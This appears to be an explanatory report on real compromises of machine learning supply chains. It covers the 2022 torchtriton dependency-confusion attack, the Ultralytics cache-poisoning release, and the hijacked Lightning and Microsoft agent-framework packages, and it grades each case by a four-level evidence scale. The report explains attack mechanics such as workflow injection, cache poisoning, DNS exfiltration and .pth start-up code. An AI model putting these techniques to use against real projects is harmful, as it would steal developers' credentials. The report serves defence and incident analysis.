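# Documented compromises of machine learning training code, dependencies and data stores

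## What is a training pipeline, and what counts as a compromise?

A training pipeline is the code, packages, data, machines, accounts and services that turn raw data into a trained machine learning model. It is roughly equivalent to a build system for ordinary software, but it takes in far more material from strangers, and it produces a file of numbers that nobody can check by reading. Since 2022, outsiders and occasionally insiders have got into parts of such pipelines. How serious each case was depends on which part they reached, what they did there and how much of it has been proven.

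Many developers publish little about how they train. Hugging Face, which runs the main public site for sharing models and datasets, is an exception. Its *SmolLM3* (2025) announced a language model with three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, also called weights, that training sets), and its *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes at length how the team built the model, including the failures. SmolLM3 is far less capable than a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, but its pipeline has most of the parts that a larger one needs. A reader can therefore follow it from downloaded text to published weights and ask at each step what an attacker could access or change. Hugging Face describes accidents during the run but no attacks.

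### From downloaded text to published weights

The raw material was filtered public web pages, source code and mathematics, mostly from existing datasets. Once prepared, the text took up about 24 terabytes. Hugging Face had three kinds of data store for it: Amazon's S3 service, a network file system that several teams shared, and fast disks inside each machine. Anyone who can write to a data store may be able to change what the model learns. The download of the public data is also the pipeline's first trust boundary, a point where data, code or requests pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) points out that files on public model and dataset hubs can include code as well as text.

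The next stage is the processing workers, machines that filter documents, remove duplicates and split the text into word fragments. They open files written by strangers and hold credentials for the data store so they can save their results, so a malicious file could give an attacker a way into the store. Their settings matter as much as their code. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) note in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that a changed routing rule can alter the make-up of a dataset without any change to the sources or the training code.

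The workers' credential is often a token: a string that grants access to an account or store to whoever holds it. A copied token works as well for a thief as for its owner until it expires or the owner cancels it. (Engineers also call the word fragments that a model reads "tokens". The two senses have nothing to do with each other.)

The training code reads the prepared data and adjusts the model's weights. Hugging Face used its own framework, Nanotron, which has about 66,000 lines. Very small edits to such code can matter, and Hugging Face warns engineers to test even a commit that "only changed two lines", as well as every harmless-looking library upgrade.

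Those libraries are dependencies, which are software packages that another program installs and runs. Most Python packages come from PyPI, the Python Package Index, a public registry. Code in a dependency normally runs with the same permissions as the program that loads it, so a bad package on a training machine can read whatever the training job can read. To measure the scale of this, Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, and the total rises to 11,508 packages when indirect dependencies are included. For every line of code that an operator chooses, nearly four more are installed that the operator didn't choose. The stack covers serving models to users as well as training them, so training alone would need fewer packages.

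A complete pipeline can be much smaller. Nanochat, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, has about 8,000 lines of code and trains a simple chat model in four hours, for about $100, on one rented machine with eight GPUs (Willison, 2025). It still depends on PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks.

Code often reaches the cluster through continuous integration and delivery (CI/CD) systems, which automatically test, build and publish software. These systems need credentials to publish. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, the credentials give access to package registries, model registries, production clusters, and registries of container images (the ready-made software environments in which jobs run). Some CI/CD systems also produce a provenance attestation, a signed statement of where and how they built a piece of software. The signature helps against someone who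 swaps the file afterwards, but not against someone inside the build system, because the malicious version comes out with a valid signature.

The main run used 384 GPUs for 24 days, according to the announcement. The cost table in the later account gives 30 days, which includes downtime. Hugging Face used a cluster scheduler called Slurm to decide which job ran on which machine. A scheduler runs other people's code on expensive hardware, so it matters a great deal who is allowed to submit jobs.

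Every two hours the training job saved a checkpoint, a snapshot of the half-trained model. Hugging Face uploaded each checkpoint to S3, deleted the local copy after confirming the backup, and fetched the latest one from S3 if a restarted job could not find it locally. This is sensible engineering, but it also makes the storage account part of the training loop, so anyone able to replace a checkpoint there could, in principle, make the run continue from weights of their choosing. Checkpoints carry a second risk when they use pickle, a Python file format long common for model weights. A pickle file can run code when a program loads it, so loading one from an untrusted source is as risky as running an untrusted program. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* mentions scanners and safer formats as practical ways to reduce the danger.

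Each checkpoint also triggered an evaluation job, which sent its scores to an experiment tracker, a service that stores the settings and results of every run. Many teams also use notebooks, which are web pages where a user types code and a server executes it. A notebook server without a password lets any visitor run commands. A tracker mostly holds records, but Cesarano and Monperrus observe that its record is the only authoritative account of how a checkpoint was produced, and nobody can regenerate that record by training again.

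After the main training run, Hugging Face trained the model further on examples, some of them written by another developer's model, and blended several checkpoints into one. The finished weights went to a model registry, a service that stores, versions and distributes models. Hugging Face's registry holds more than two million models, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026). Someone who can upload there under a trusted name can get their version to everyone who downloads that model afterward.

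Developers' own machines are an easily overlooked part of the pipeline. A developer's laptop often holds access tokens for many of the other parts. Training teams can also be tiny, and Hugging Face says two or three people could now pretrain a model like Meta's Llama 3. A team that small has few laptops to protect, but each one probably gives access to more of the pipeline.

### Theft, tampering and disruption

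A threat model is a written account of what a system must protect, who might attack it, how they might do so, and what is assumed to be safe. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists 22 types of threat to the AI supply chain alone. Threats to a training pipeline can be grouped into three kinds of harm.

Theft is a loss of confidentiality, in which someone copies weights, private training data, source code or tokens and leaves the originals in place. Tampering, or an integrity compromise, is an unauthorised change to code, data, weights or settings. Disruption is a loss of availability, as when jobs stop, files vanish, or someone else's program occupies the GPUs. Hugging Face once caused a disruption by accident. On the final day of training the StarCoder model, a leftover command in a script deleted the whole folder of checkpoints. A copy from the previous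 day survived, so only one day of work was lost. An intruder with permission to delete files could do the same on purpose, and might also target the backups.

One harm often leads to another, which tends to muddle descriptions of incidents. Suppose an attacker adds code to a popular package to copy tokens from every machine that installs it. The attacker has tampered with the package and stolen tokens from an AI company that installed it. Nobody has yet tampered with a model, although a stolen token with write access to the training data would make that possible. Describing this case as "attackers compromised the AI supply chain" is accurate, but it omits what was tampered with, what was stolen, and whether a model was affected.

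### Four levels of evidence

Public cases also differ in how much anyone has established about them. They fall into four levels, which an invented example can illustrate. In it, a company keeps the cleaned text for a small language model in a storage bucket, a named container for files in a cloud service.

Level 1 is exposure. Somebody scanning the internet notices that the bucket's settings let anyone read and overwrite its files, but it is unknown whether anyone has done so.

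Level 2 is access that researchers have demonstrated. For example, a security researcher lists the files in a company's data store, uploads a harmless one, reads it back, deletes it and tells the company. This shows that no other control would have stopped an outsider. If the researcher had only read files, the test would show that theft was possible, but tampering would still be a guess. A careful researcher may well stop at reading, because writing to someone else's store can do damage and may be illegal.

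Level 3 is confirmed intrusion. The company checks its access logs and finds that an unknown account replaced forty of the text files three weeks before the researcher's visit. This is an integrity compromise of the data store, but the model may be unaffected if the training job never read those files. Hugging Face, for example, eventually copied SmolLM3's whole dataset onto each machine's disks. A later change to the copy in S3 could have reached the model only if someone had copied the data from S3 to a machine again.

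Level 4 is a confirmed effect on a model. The company's records show that the training job read the replaced files. Tests show that the finished model recommends a product the planted text praised, while a model trained on the original files does not.

The levels grade the strength of the evidence, not severity. An exposed bucket containing unreleased weights may be more serious than a confirmed intrusion by someone who wanted free GPUs. A case can also have different levels for different harms, such as level 3 for theft and level 1 for tampering.

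Level 4 is hard to reach even for a company that is looking. If ordinary software has a reproducible build, an investigator can rebuild the program from source and compare the result bit for bit with the suspect copy. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that this fails for models because the order of GPU operations and the rounding of numbers vary between runs. These differences compound over millions of steps, so two untampered runs of the same procedure end with different weights. An investigator can use a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, to detect whether somebody altered a checkpoint after its owner recorded the hash, but not whether the training that produced the checkpoint was compromised.

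The model's behaviour is an unreliable guide to whether something went wrong in training. About a trillion word fragments into SmolLM3's training run, the model was scoring worse than a smaller predecessor had at the same stage, although the usual training curve looked fine. Hugging Face traced the problem to GPUs that held different parts of the model but had started from the same random seed, and restarted the run. The team caught the fault because it had saved checkpoints of the older model for comparison. This bug was accidental and weakened the model generally, whereas a backdoor, meaning planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, need not lower any score. Cesarano and Monperrus cite earlier work showing that a maliciously trained model can pass standard validation.

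### Reports, boasts and denials

Much of what the public learns about compromises comes from people with partial knowledge and an interest in how those compromises are described. A vulnerability report describes a software flaw and what an attacker could do with it. For any particular company, that falls short even of level 1, because the company has to be running the affected version, set up in the affected way, somewhere an attacker can reach it. A high severity score shows little about who was using the software. Security firms that publish these reports often also sell protection, which gives them a reason to emphasize the worst case but doesn't make their findings wrong.

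An attacker who claims to have stolen a company's training data usually wants money or reputation, and a bigger claim brings more of both. Sample files support the claim, but they may come from an older leak, a supplier, or a public dataset. Genuine samples prove that the attacker obtained those files, but not that the attacker could change them. The claim reaches level 3 when the victim, or an investigator who has seen the logs, confirms it. Dismissing such claims outright would still be a mistake, because the attacker is sometimes the only person who knows what happened and is willing to talk.

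A company's statement that it has "no evidence of" tampering is harder to read. Months of forensic work may lie behind it, or an afternoon with logs that go back thirty days. The wording may cover customer data and leave out weights and training code. What the statement is worth depends on the chance that the search would have found something. Let *p* be the probability of tampering before anyone looked, and *d* the probability that the search would catch tampering if it had happened, and assume that the search never raises a false alarm. After a search that finds nothing, the probability of tampering is

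*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

If the initial probability of a compromise is 10%, a search that finds nothing lowers it to about 0.6% if the search would catch 95% of real cases, but only to about 8% if it would catch 20%. The chance of catching a real case, *d*, may well be high for theft from a bucket with complete access logs. It is probably low for a change to the weights during training, since nobody can repeat the run exactly or rebuild its records afterwards, unless the company kept detailed logs from the start in a place the intruder could not reach.

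## How did the 2022 PyTorch nightly attack work?

At Christmas 2022, an attacker uploaded a malicious package to PyPI under the name of one of PyTorch's dependencies. For about five days, pip, Python's standard package installer, put that package on the machines of Linux users who installed PyTorch's nightly build, an automatic daily release of unfinished code for people who want new features early. The attacker only had to register a name that nobody had claimed on PyPI, a technique called dependency confusion. This didn't require taking over a genuine package's releases, or reaching PyTorch's build machines as researchers later did.

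### One name on two indexes

An index is a server that lists packages and the files for each version. Many organisations run their own alongside PyPI. *PEP 766* (Sarahan, 2024), a Python design proposal, gives some of the reasons: PyPI limits file sizes, different GPUs need different builds, and some packages are only for internal use.

Suppose a company publishes a package called fastgrid only on its own index. Fastgrid also needs public packages, so the company tells its staff to install it with pip's `--extra-index-url` option, which makes pip search the company's index as well as PyPI. This works as long as nobody else uses the name. But anyone can register an unused name on PyPI, and the install command doesn't specify which index fastgrid should come from. Once a stranger registers the name, pip finds fastgrid in both places and treats the two copies as versions of one package. If it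 installs the stranger's copy, the stranger's code can run on the user's machine.

*PEP 708* (Stufft, 2023) traces the problem to package naming. Python has no global set of package names. Each index has its own, and installers merge them without checking that the same people own a given name in each index.

The security researcher Alex Birsan made the technique famous in February 2021. He used it to get into 35 large companies, including Microsoft, Apple, Netflix and Tesla, according to Malwarebytes' *Researcher's audacious hack demonstrates new type of supply-chain attack* (2021). He earned more than $130,000 in bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of flaws. Others copied the technique within days. PortSwigger's *Novel supply chain attack detected in the wild* describes how an unknown PyPI account registered three library names used in four products of the software company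 Qentinel. The fake libraries lacked Qentinel's code, so its builds failed, which revealed the attack.

Python developers had known about the weakness for years. In October 2014, a developer signing as holger suggested on a mailing list that pip's help text carry a warning. *The sad and insecure state of commercial private package indexes* (Gebauer, 2017) found two commercial services recommending the unsafe option to their customers. The US National Vulnerability Database lists the flaw as *CVE-2018-20225*, with a note that the behaviour is reportedly intended and that users are responsible for using the option securely. According to Safety's entry for the same CVE, pip got a warning in version 21.1, more than a year before the PyTorch attack.

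PyTorch users were poorly placed to guard against the attack. Stufft explains that PyTorch designed its nightly index to be used together with PyPI. adamcysec's *PyTorch Dependency Confusion Attack* reproduces the usual install command, which included `--extra-index-url`. People who followed the normal procedure were therefore exposed, and most had no reason to know that the torchtriton package existed.

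### Does PyPI take precedence?

In the attack, pip installed the malicious package instead of the official one. PyTorch attributed this to a rule that the "PyPI index takes precedence", but pip has no such rule. According to pip's *Finding and choosing files (index and PackageFinder)*, pip gathers candidate files from every configured index, discards unsuitable ones, sorts the rest and takes the best. Stufft adds that pip ignores which index a file came from when choosing. In practice, pip usually installs the highest version.

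With invented version numbers, and a user who asks for fastgrid without specifying a version, the rule gives these results:

| On the company's index | On PyPI | What pip installs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4.0 | nothing | 1.4.0 from the company |
| 1.4.0 | 1.2.0 | 1.4.0 from the company |
| 1.4.0 | 1.4.0 | either copy |
| 1.4.0+gpu | 1.4.0 | 1.4.0+gpu from the company |
| 1.4.0 | 99.0.0 | 99.0.0 from PyPI |

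Pip doesn't actually give PyPI precedence, since it would install the company's 1.4.0 over PyPI's 1.2.0. When both indexes hold the same version, pip has no defined rule for choosing between them, according to a participant in the Python forum thread *Addressing dependency version confusion exploit chain*. Adding a suffix such as "+gpu" to the company's version makes pip choose it, because pip ranks versions with these local labels above the plain version and PyPI doesn't accept them, as Sarahan notes.

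Restricting the version gives little protection, since the attacker chooses the version number. If fastgrid's users ask for any version below 2, pip discards 99.0.0, but the attacker can upload 1.99.0 instead. If they ask for exactly 1.4.0, the attacker can upload a file with that version number too, and pip might choose it. Users who also specify the file's hash are safe, provided the hash came from the genuine file, because pip then rejects any other file. But Stufft doubts that most people will maintain hashes, and a nightly build would need new ones every day.

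PyTorch's notice doesn't give the version numbers of the two torchtriton packages. If pip followed its documented rule, the malicious copy either had the higher number or had the same number and was chosen over the real one. To support its statement, PyTorch linked to a long-running discussion of whether pip should let users rank indexes.

### What the malicious package took

PyTorch learned of the package at about 4:40 pm GMT on Friday 30 December and published a notice the next day. It told everyone who had installed the nightly build on Linux through pip between 25 and 30 December to uninstall it immediately. Users of the stable releases were not affected.

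Torchtriton was PyTorch's own packaging of Triton, a tool for writing fast GPU code. The malicious version contained an extra program that ran when something imported the triton package. PyTorch doesn't import it by default, so some people who installed the bad package probably never ran the program. The opening of PyTorch's notice implies that installation alone was enough to run it, but the notice later specifies the import. PyTorch gave no download count, which would be a poor measure of victims anyway because automated builds can download the same package many times and some machines that downloaded it would never have imported it.

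The program collected the machine's name, the user's name, the current folder, the network's name servers and all environment variables, where engineers often keep access tokens. It also read the system's list of user accounts, the user's Git settings, up to 1,000 files from the home folder, and the folder that holds SSH keys, which let their holder log in to other machines without a password.

The program sent all this out in encrypted DNS queries. DNS translates website names into network addresses. When a computer looks up a name, its query ends up at a server run by the owner of that domain. An attacker who owns a domain can have a program look up long invented names containing pieces of stolen data, and then read the data from the server's records. Many firewalls restrict other traffic but let DNS through, because almost all internet software depends on it.

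The program skipped any file of 99,999 bytes or more, so it could steal keys, tokens and training scripts, but not the weights of a language model, which are far larger. The direct risk to an AI team was mostly the loss of credentials.

The case reaches level 3, confirmed intrusion, for the integrity of the nightly build's dependencies, because PyTorch's notice confirms that a tampered package reached users through the normal install command. The evidence of theft is weaker, since PyTorch described what the program does but identified no victim and didn't estimate how much data got out. Nobody has shown that the attack altered a model, which would be level 4. The functions PyTorch listed all read or upload data, and none changes training code, data or weights. Someone with a stolen SSH key could perhaps have entered a training cluster later and changed things there.

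### The uploader's explanation

The uploader wrote on the package's PyPI page that this was not the real torchtriton and that they had put it there "to discover dependency confusion vulnerabilities". A user copied the message into the PyTorch forum thread *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain between December 25th and December 30th, 2022* and asked whether it was true. Another participant replied that they would not trust the message and assumed it was misleading.

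The claim could be true, since Birsan had done something similar and companies had paid him for it. But an uploader can write anything on a package page, and PyTorch's notice doesn't mention the claim or name the uploader. Checking the claim would require confirming who the uploader was and finding evidence of what happened to the files. Even if the promise to delete them was sincere, outsiders would find it hard to verify that they had been deleted. The program's behaviour also counts against the claim, because it copied SSH keys when a machine name and a user name would have been enough to prove that code had run on someone's computer. Whether the claim was true made little practical difference to the victims, who had to replace their keys either way.

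### How PyTorch repaired it

PyTorch withdrew every nightly package that depended on torchtriton, renamed the dependency pytorch-triton, and registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat of the attack. It also asked PyPI's security team to delete the malicious version and transfer the torchtriton name to PyTorch. A user in the PyTorch forum thread found the code change that removed torchtriton. It was timestamped 22:49 GMT on 30 December, about six hours after PyTorch first heard of the problem.

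Such placeholders are common, and a participant in the thread noted that NVIDIA uses them for its own packages. Each one protects only one name, so a project has to remember to claim another whenever it adds an internal dependency. The participant didn't know whether PyTorch had an automatic check for this. Stufft points out that a registry may also refuse a placeholder because the name is too generic or because its rules forbid reserving names defensively.

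### What installers have changed since

pip's default is the same in 2026 as it was in 2022. Brabban, in *How to get pwned with --extra-index-url*, offers public test packages with which anyone can check this. In January 2026 a contributor proposed an option to stop at the first index that has the package (Ashutosh0x (2026), in *Implement --index-strategy to mitigate dependency confusion*). The proposal would have left the default alone, and it was still open in mid-February. The highlights of pip 26.2, in PyPA's *Announcement* (2026), include no such option. A contributor to the forum thread *How to handle Security blocking PyPi.org* explained that the maintainers don't oppose the idea in principle, but nobody had offered a proposal that answered all the questions, and "we're all burned out on the subject".

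Other installers limit which indexes they search for a package. Pipenv now ties each package to a named index, and it deprecated searching all indexes for security reasons, according to Pipenv's *Package Indexes*. The newer installer uv searches indexes in order and stops at the first one that has the package. PyPI comes last by default. Astral's *Package indexes*, part of uv's documentation, cites the torchtriton attack as an example of what this rule is meant to prevent. In every row of the fastgrid table, uv would install the company's copy.

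The rule has had some gaps. If login to the private index failed, uv used to move on to the next index, possibly PyPI. Blue describes the change that stopped this in *Make uv's first-index strategy more secure by default*. PyTorch's users also have a reason to turn the protection off. PyTorch's index carries old copies of a few common packages, such as the numerical library NumPy, so a project that needs a newer NumPy can fail to install. arampatzis, in *uv*, avoids this with the setting `unsafe-best-match`, which restores pip's behaviour and the original risk.

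A safer setting takes only specified packages from PyTorch's index and everything else from PyPI. But according to Astral's description, a user who specifies only torch would still get its dependencies from PyPI, which in December 2022 would have included the malicious torchtriton. To avoid this, the user would have had to specify torchtriton too.

Stufft rejected ranked indexes for *PEP 708* because Python's developers had spent more than 15 years teaching users that the order of indexes has no meaning, and because a wrong order fails silently. He proposed that installers stop with an error when two indexes offer the same package name, unless the indexes publish matching information that links them. I think this is the better design in principle, but it depends on work that volunteers haven't finished. *PEP 708* was accepted provisionally in its forum discussion because it doesn't oblige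 installers to use the information. Final acceptance requires working versions in PyPI, another index and pip, and the proposal was still provisional in early 2026. Sarahan has since asked for ranked indexes to be reconsidered, mainly to make GPU-specific builds easier to manage.

Organisations can avoid the problem by copying the public packages they need into their own index and using pip's `--index-url`, which replaces PyPI. They then have to run and update that index. Provenance attestations offer limited protection against this kind of attack because the attacker was the registered owner of torchtriton on PyPI, so an attestation could have correctly confirmed that the file came from its publisher.

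pip did gain a different defence in 2026. Version 26.0 added an option to ignore files uploaded after a given date, as ichard26 (2026), in *What's new in pip 26.0*, explains, and version 26.1 lets users give the limit as a number of days. InfoQ (2026) calls this a dependency cooldown. A seven-day cooldown on PyPI would have blocked torchtriton, assuming the upload was no earlier than 25 December, because PyTorch learned of it within five days. Applied to every index, however, it would also block the latest nightly build. uv can set a separate limit for each index, so a user could wait a week for packages from PyPI and still take today's build from PyTorch. The method depends on somebody else noticing the malicious package before the week is over.

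## How are genuine machine learning packages hijacked?

A hijacker publishes a malicious new version of a package people already use, under its real name. The torchtriton attacker, by contrast, used a name that nobody had claimed on PyPI. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* explains why hijacking is worse for users: developers trust the name, automated systems may accept the package by default, and scanners have no odd spelling to detect.

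In 2026, malicious versions of Microsoft's own agent-framework package came from Microsoft's publishing account, so checking the publisher would have reassured a careful developer. By contrast, microsoft-agents-auth-service, the package in OSV's *MAL-2026-3322* (2026), only had a name that sounded like Microsoft's.

In all the attacks below, hijackers released the malicious code under new version numbers, so projects set to install an exact older version kept the clean code.

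### Routes to a malicious release

The simplest way to hijack a package is to steal a publishing token, which lets the holder upload a release from any computer without changing the project's source code. On 19 May 2026 someone uploaded three malicious versions of durabletask, a Microsoft library for cloud workflows, within 35 minutes. StepSecurity found no matching releases or build runs in Microsoft's repository. SafeDep's *Malicious durabletask on PyPI* attributes the uploads to a compromised PyPI token. PyPI's Trusted Publishing avoids long-lived tokens by giving the build system a short-lived credential after verifying its identity.

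Attackers can also manipulate the build workflow, the list of steps that a CI/CD system follows. Open-source projects on GitHub often run automatic jobs on pull requests, which are changes that anyone can propose. GitHub normally keeps the project's secrets out of jobs run on a stranger's pull request, but the `pull_request_target` trigger runs the job with the project's own permissions. If such a job executes any part of the pull request as a command, a stranger can run commands inside the project. Nesbitt (2026), in *GitHub Actions is the weakest link*, complains that GitHub has warned about this in its documentation since 2021 but still has no technical guardrail on the trigger. JFrog's *pull_request_target Exploitation* describes the flaw in xorbitsai/inference, a machine learning project whose vulnerable job held passwords for publishing both its Python packages and its container images.

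An attacker can also take over the build machine itself. The clearest machine learning case is a demonstration by two researchers, John Stawinski of the security firm Praetorian and Adnan Khan, who got into machines that PyTorch used for testing in 2023 and published their account in early 2024. These were self-hosted runners, build machines that a project operates itself instead of using GitHub's. According to Willison (2024), the researchers corrected a typo, which made them "contributors", and PyTorch's settings then let jobs from their later pull requests run without manual approval.

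Their next pull request gave them lasting control of three runners. PyTorch didn't wipe these machines between jobs, so the researchers could wait for a legitimate job and copy its token. From there they obtained two GitHub tokens covering more than 93 PyTorch repositories, and cloud keys with write access to a store of PyTorch releases. As proof, they added Stawinski's name to the title of one release. They did not change the downloads, and they reported the problem to Meta in August 2023.

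That is level 2 evidence. SecurityWeek's *New Class of CI/CD Attacks Could Have Led to PyTorch Supply Chain* accordingly says it could have led to a compromise. The article leaves open whether an attacker had already used the same route. The researchers deleted the logs of their own jobs, and a real intruder could have done the same.

### Ultralytics, December 2024

Ultralytics develops the YOLO models, which recognise objects in images, and publishes a package for training and running them. On 4 December 2024 a GitHub user called openimbot opened two draft pull requests from branches whose names contained commands. According to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack*, a workflow for formatting code used the `pull_request_target` trigger and inserted the branch name without sanitising it. Wiz's *Ultralytics AI Library Hacked via GitHub for Cryptomining* notes that someone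 had already reported a similar flaw in another Ultralytics repository. The advisory for that flaw, Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub Actions Script Injection in `ultralytics/actions`*, also describes commands hidden in a branch name.

The formatting job couldn't publish anything, so the attacker used it to put altered files in the build cache. A cache keeps files, such as downloaded dependencies, so that later jobs don't have to fetch them again. GitHub shares cache entries from a project's main branch with jobs on other branches, and the formatting job counted as running on the main branch. The source code on GitHub stayed clean, but when the genuine release job restored the altered files, they added malicious code to the package during the build, as Nesbitt explains.

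Khan (2024) had described this technique in *The Monsters in Your Build Cache* seven months before the Ultralytics attack. He recalls that his scanner kept finding jobs that ran strangers' code but had only a read-only token and no access to secrets. He dismissed these as false alarms until he realized that such a job could alter later ones through the cache. GitGuardian's *The Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack* reports that the attacker copied Khan's published demonstration.

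The first two malicious versions of Ultralytics, 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, used victims' computers to mine the cryptocurrency Monero. *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024) suggests that users noticed before any security company did. One user saw that the code on PyPI differed from the code on GitHub, and another reported a processor running at 100%. Google's notebook service, Colab, banned some users for suspected abuse.

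Ultralytics then published two clean versions, but the attacker returned on 7 December with 8.3.45 and 8.3.46. This time the attacker didn't need the cache. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) found that the build workflow still had access to an old, unrevoked PyPI token, possibly left over from before Ultralytics adopted Trusted Publishing. Version 8.3.45 copied environment variables and a list of files in the current folder, and 8.3.46 went back to mining.

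*Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) reports the contents of the web pages where the attacker collected the stolen data. The Linux page received 100 requests in 43 seconds, from 24 network addresses. Forty-four of the requests came from GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI/CD service, and four came from SageMaker, Amazon's service for training models. Each affected run sent two requests, so the 100 requests came from about 50 runs. The attacker's free account stored only the first 100 requests per page. The attacker had one page for Linux and one for Mac, so they can have received data from only about 100 runs through this version, all within the first couple of minutes.

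An installer that required provenance attestations would have blocked only the second pair of releases, which had none. The first pair's attestations showed PyPI that those releases had come through Ultralytics' normal workflow, so investigators knew to look at the source code or the build.

The evidence reaches level 3 for tampering with the package, but nobody has shown an effect on a model. Scanners on Hugging Face flagged several Ultralytics models as malicious at the time, but Schulz and colleagues examined the alerts and concluded that they were false alarms.

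### PyTorch Lightning, 30 April 2026

PyTorch Lightning handles the routine parts of a training program, such as running the training loop and saving checkpoints. Semgrep's *Shai-Hulud Themed Malware Found in the PyTorch Lightning AI Training Library* (2026) says that teams building image classifiers or fine-tuning language models often have it somewhere among their dependencies. This makes the package an excellent target for anyone trying to steal training teams' credentials.

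On 30 April 2026, an attacker published malicious versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 of the PyPI package `lightning` 13 minutes apart. Sonatype stresses that 2.6.3 was not a fix. Costa compared the two versions in *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise* and found that the attacker had removed debugging messages from 2.6.3, which suggests that a person was adjusting the attack by hand.

The malicious code started when a program imported the package. It downloaded a legitimate tool for running JavaScript and used it to run an 11-megabyte program that searched for cloud keys, GitHub tokens and publishing tokens. According to GCVE's *Malicious code in lightning (PyPI)* (2026), the program also read the memory of other processes and tried to use stolen credentials to spread to other packages.

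The security company Socket's automated scanner detected the attack in 18 minutes, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Lightning PyPI compromise import time supply chain attack*, and PyPI quarantined the releases within hours. An automated build that ran in those first 18 minutes would still have installed the package. When a researcher raised the problem on the project's GitHub page, an account called pl-ghost, which appeared to belong to the project, closed the report within about a minute and replied with a meme telling the developer to be silent. This made it harder to warn other users. Costa considers the account's behavior consistent with a hijacking, but Lightning AI, the company behind the package, had not confirmed one.

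Nobody has publicly established how the attacker got in. The project's GitHub page has no release or build run for either malicious version. The attacker's copies came from a machine with a newer version of Python than the previous genuine release used. The normal workflow publishes three related packages within seconds of each other, but only lightning received malicious versions. This suggests someone used a valid credential outside the normal build. Sonatype blames a compromised publisher account. Costa is rightly more careful, because a leaked token or an infected developer's laptop would have left the same traces.

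Lightning AI's advisory, last updated on 12 May, describes the cause as "still under investigation". The copy in OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026), published on 29 June, gives the same description. It also lists the affected package as pytorch-lightning, as does GitLab's *CVE-2026-44484* (2026). Costa found that pytorch-lightning, a separate package from the same project, never had a version 2.6.2 or 2.6.3. A team that searched its machines for that name could miss the malicious package.

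Attestations would not have helped here. Genuine releases of lightning didn't have them either, so their absence was no warning.

Public reports link the attack to a series that included the March attack on the LiteLLM package, mainly because the code is similar. A group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility, but nobody has verified the claim.

### Microsoft's agent-framework, 17 November 2026

Agent-framework is a toolkit for building AI agents, programs in which a language model plans steps and uses other software. Training runs don't need it, but a developer may well install it on a machine that also holds training credentials, and the malicious versions searched for Hugging Face tokens as well as cloud keys.

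PyPI quarantined version 1.26.1 after 31 minutes. Two minutes later the attacker published 1.26.2, which stayed up for about eight minutes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*. Blocking the first release evidently left the attacker able to publish. PyPI (2024) introduced quarantine to mark a whole project as potentially harmful and make it hard to install, and the Python Developer Tooling Handbook adds that it stops further uploads. If quarantine does stop uploads, PyPI must at first have blocked only the one release.

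In the second version, the attacker hid the code better and targeted more credentials. Both versions still installed Microsoft's genuine core package, so the toolkit kept working normally, according to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework*.

The malicious code also requested new credentials, which makes the cleanup harder. Cloud machines and build jobs can often request short-lived tokens from their provider without a password, and code running on them can do the same. StepSecurity cautioned that nobody had confirmed that any of these requests succeeded, and that replacing stored passwords would not cancel tokens already issued. Trusted Publishing removes the token that a thief could keep for months, but malicious code inside the publishing job may still be able to request a short-lived one.

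None of the reports that Help Net Security reviewed explains how the attacker got publishing rights. Researchers suspect the attacker had access to an account that could publish the package, according to Infobae's *Una herramienta de Microsoft escondía malware capaz de robar claves de GitHub* (2026). Microsoft made some of its repositories private during its investigation. According to ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen*, Microsoft still couldn't say at the end of November when the toolkit's source code would be public again.

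### Installation, import and start-up

A malicious package's access depends partly on when its code runs. Suppose a team builds a container image on a build server on Monday, then uses it on Tuesday to start a training job on 64 GPUs.

A package supplied as source code can run its own build script during installation, whereas pip only unpacks a wheel, the usual ready-made format. The fake Microsoft package started searching for SSH keys during installation. In the example, such code runs on Monday, on the build server, with that server's credentials. It doesn't reach the GPU machines unless it also changes the image.

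Malicious code that runs on import starts when a training job imports the package. It runs inside the job, where it can usually read the training data and write checkpoints. A job on 64 GPUs typically uses one process per GPU, so the code might start 64 times. The compromised Lightning package ran its malicious code on import. Semgrep writes that installing the package was enough to activate the code, but that contradicts its own summary and Costa's analysis of the files.

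The malicious code in agent-framework ran at the third moment, when Python starts. At start-up, Python reads any files ending in .pth in its package folder. These files usually list extra folders to search for code, but they can also contain import statements, which Python runs every time it starts. The .pth file in version 1.26.2 was 23 bytes long, according to IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten*. In the example, the malicious code would run in every Python program started from the image, including data processing and evaluation, even if none of them used agent-framework.

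Phoenix Security's *Miasma Worm Reaches Microsoft Azure and PyPI*, which covers an earlier wave of such packages in June 2026, reports that running pip also triggers the code. Uninstalling the package with pip would therefore run the malware again. StepSecurity told victims to isolate their machines before running Python or pip again.

The miner in the first two compromised Ultralytics versions started only when a program created a YOLO model, so a test that installed and imported the package would not have detected it.

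### How many machines installed them?

| Malicious versions | Time available | Downloads of the whole project |
|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics 8.3.41, 8.3.42, 8.3.45, 8.3.46 | Over 12 hours (Schulz and colleagues) | 61 million in total (Schulz and colleagues) |
| lightning 2.6.2, 2.6.3 | Quarantined "within hours" (Costa) | Over 11 million a month (Costa) |
| agent-framework 1.26.1 | 31 minutes (TechRadar) | 192,534 a month (OX Security, in Help Net Security) |
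| agent-framework 1.26.2 | About 8 minutes (TechRadar) | Same project |

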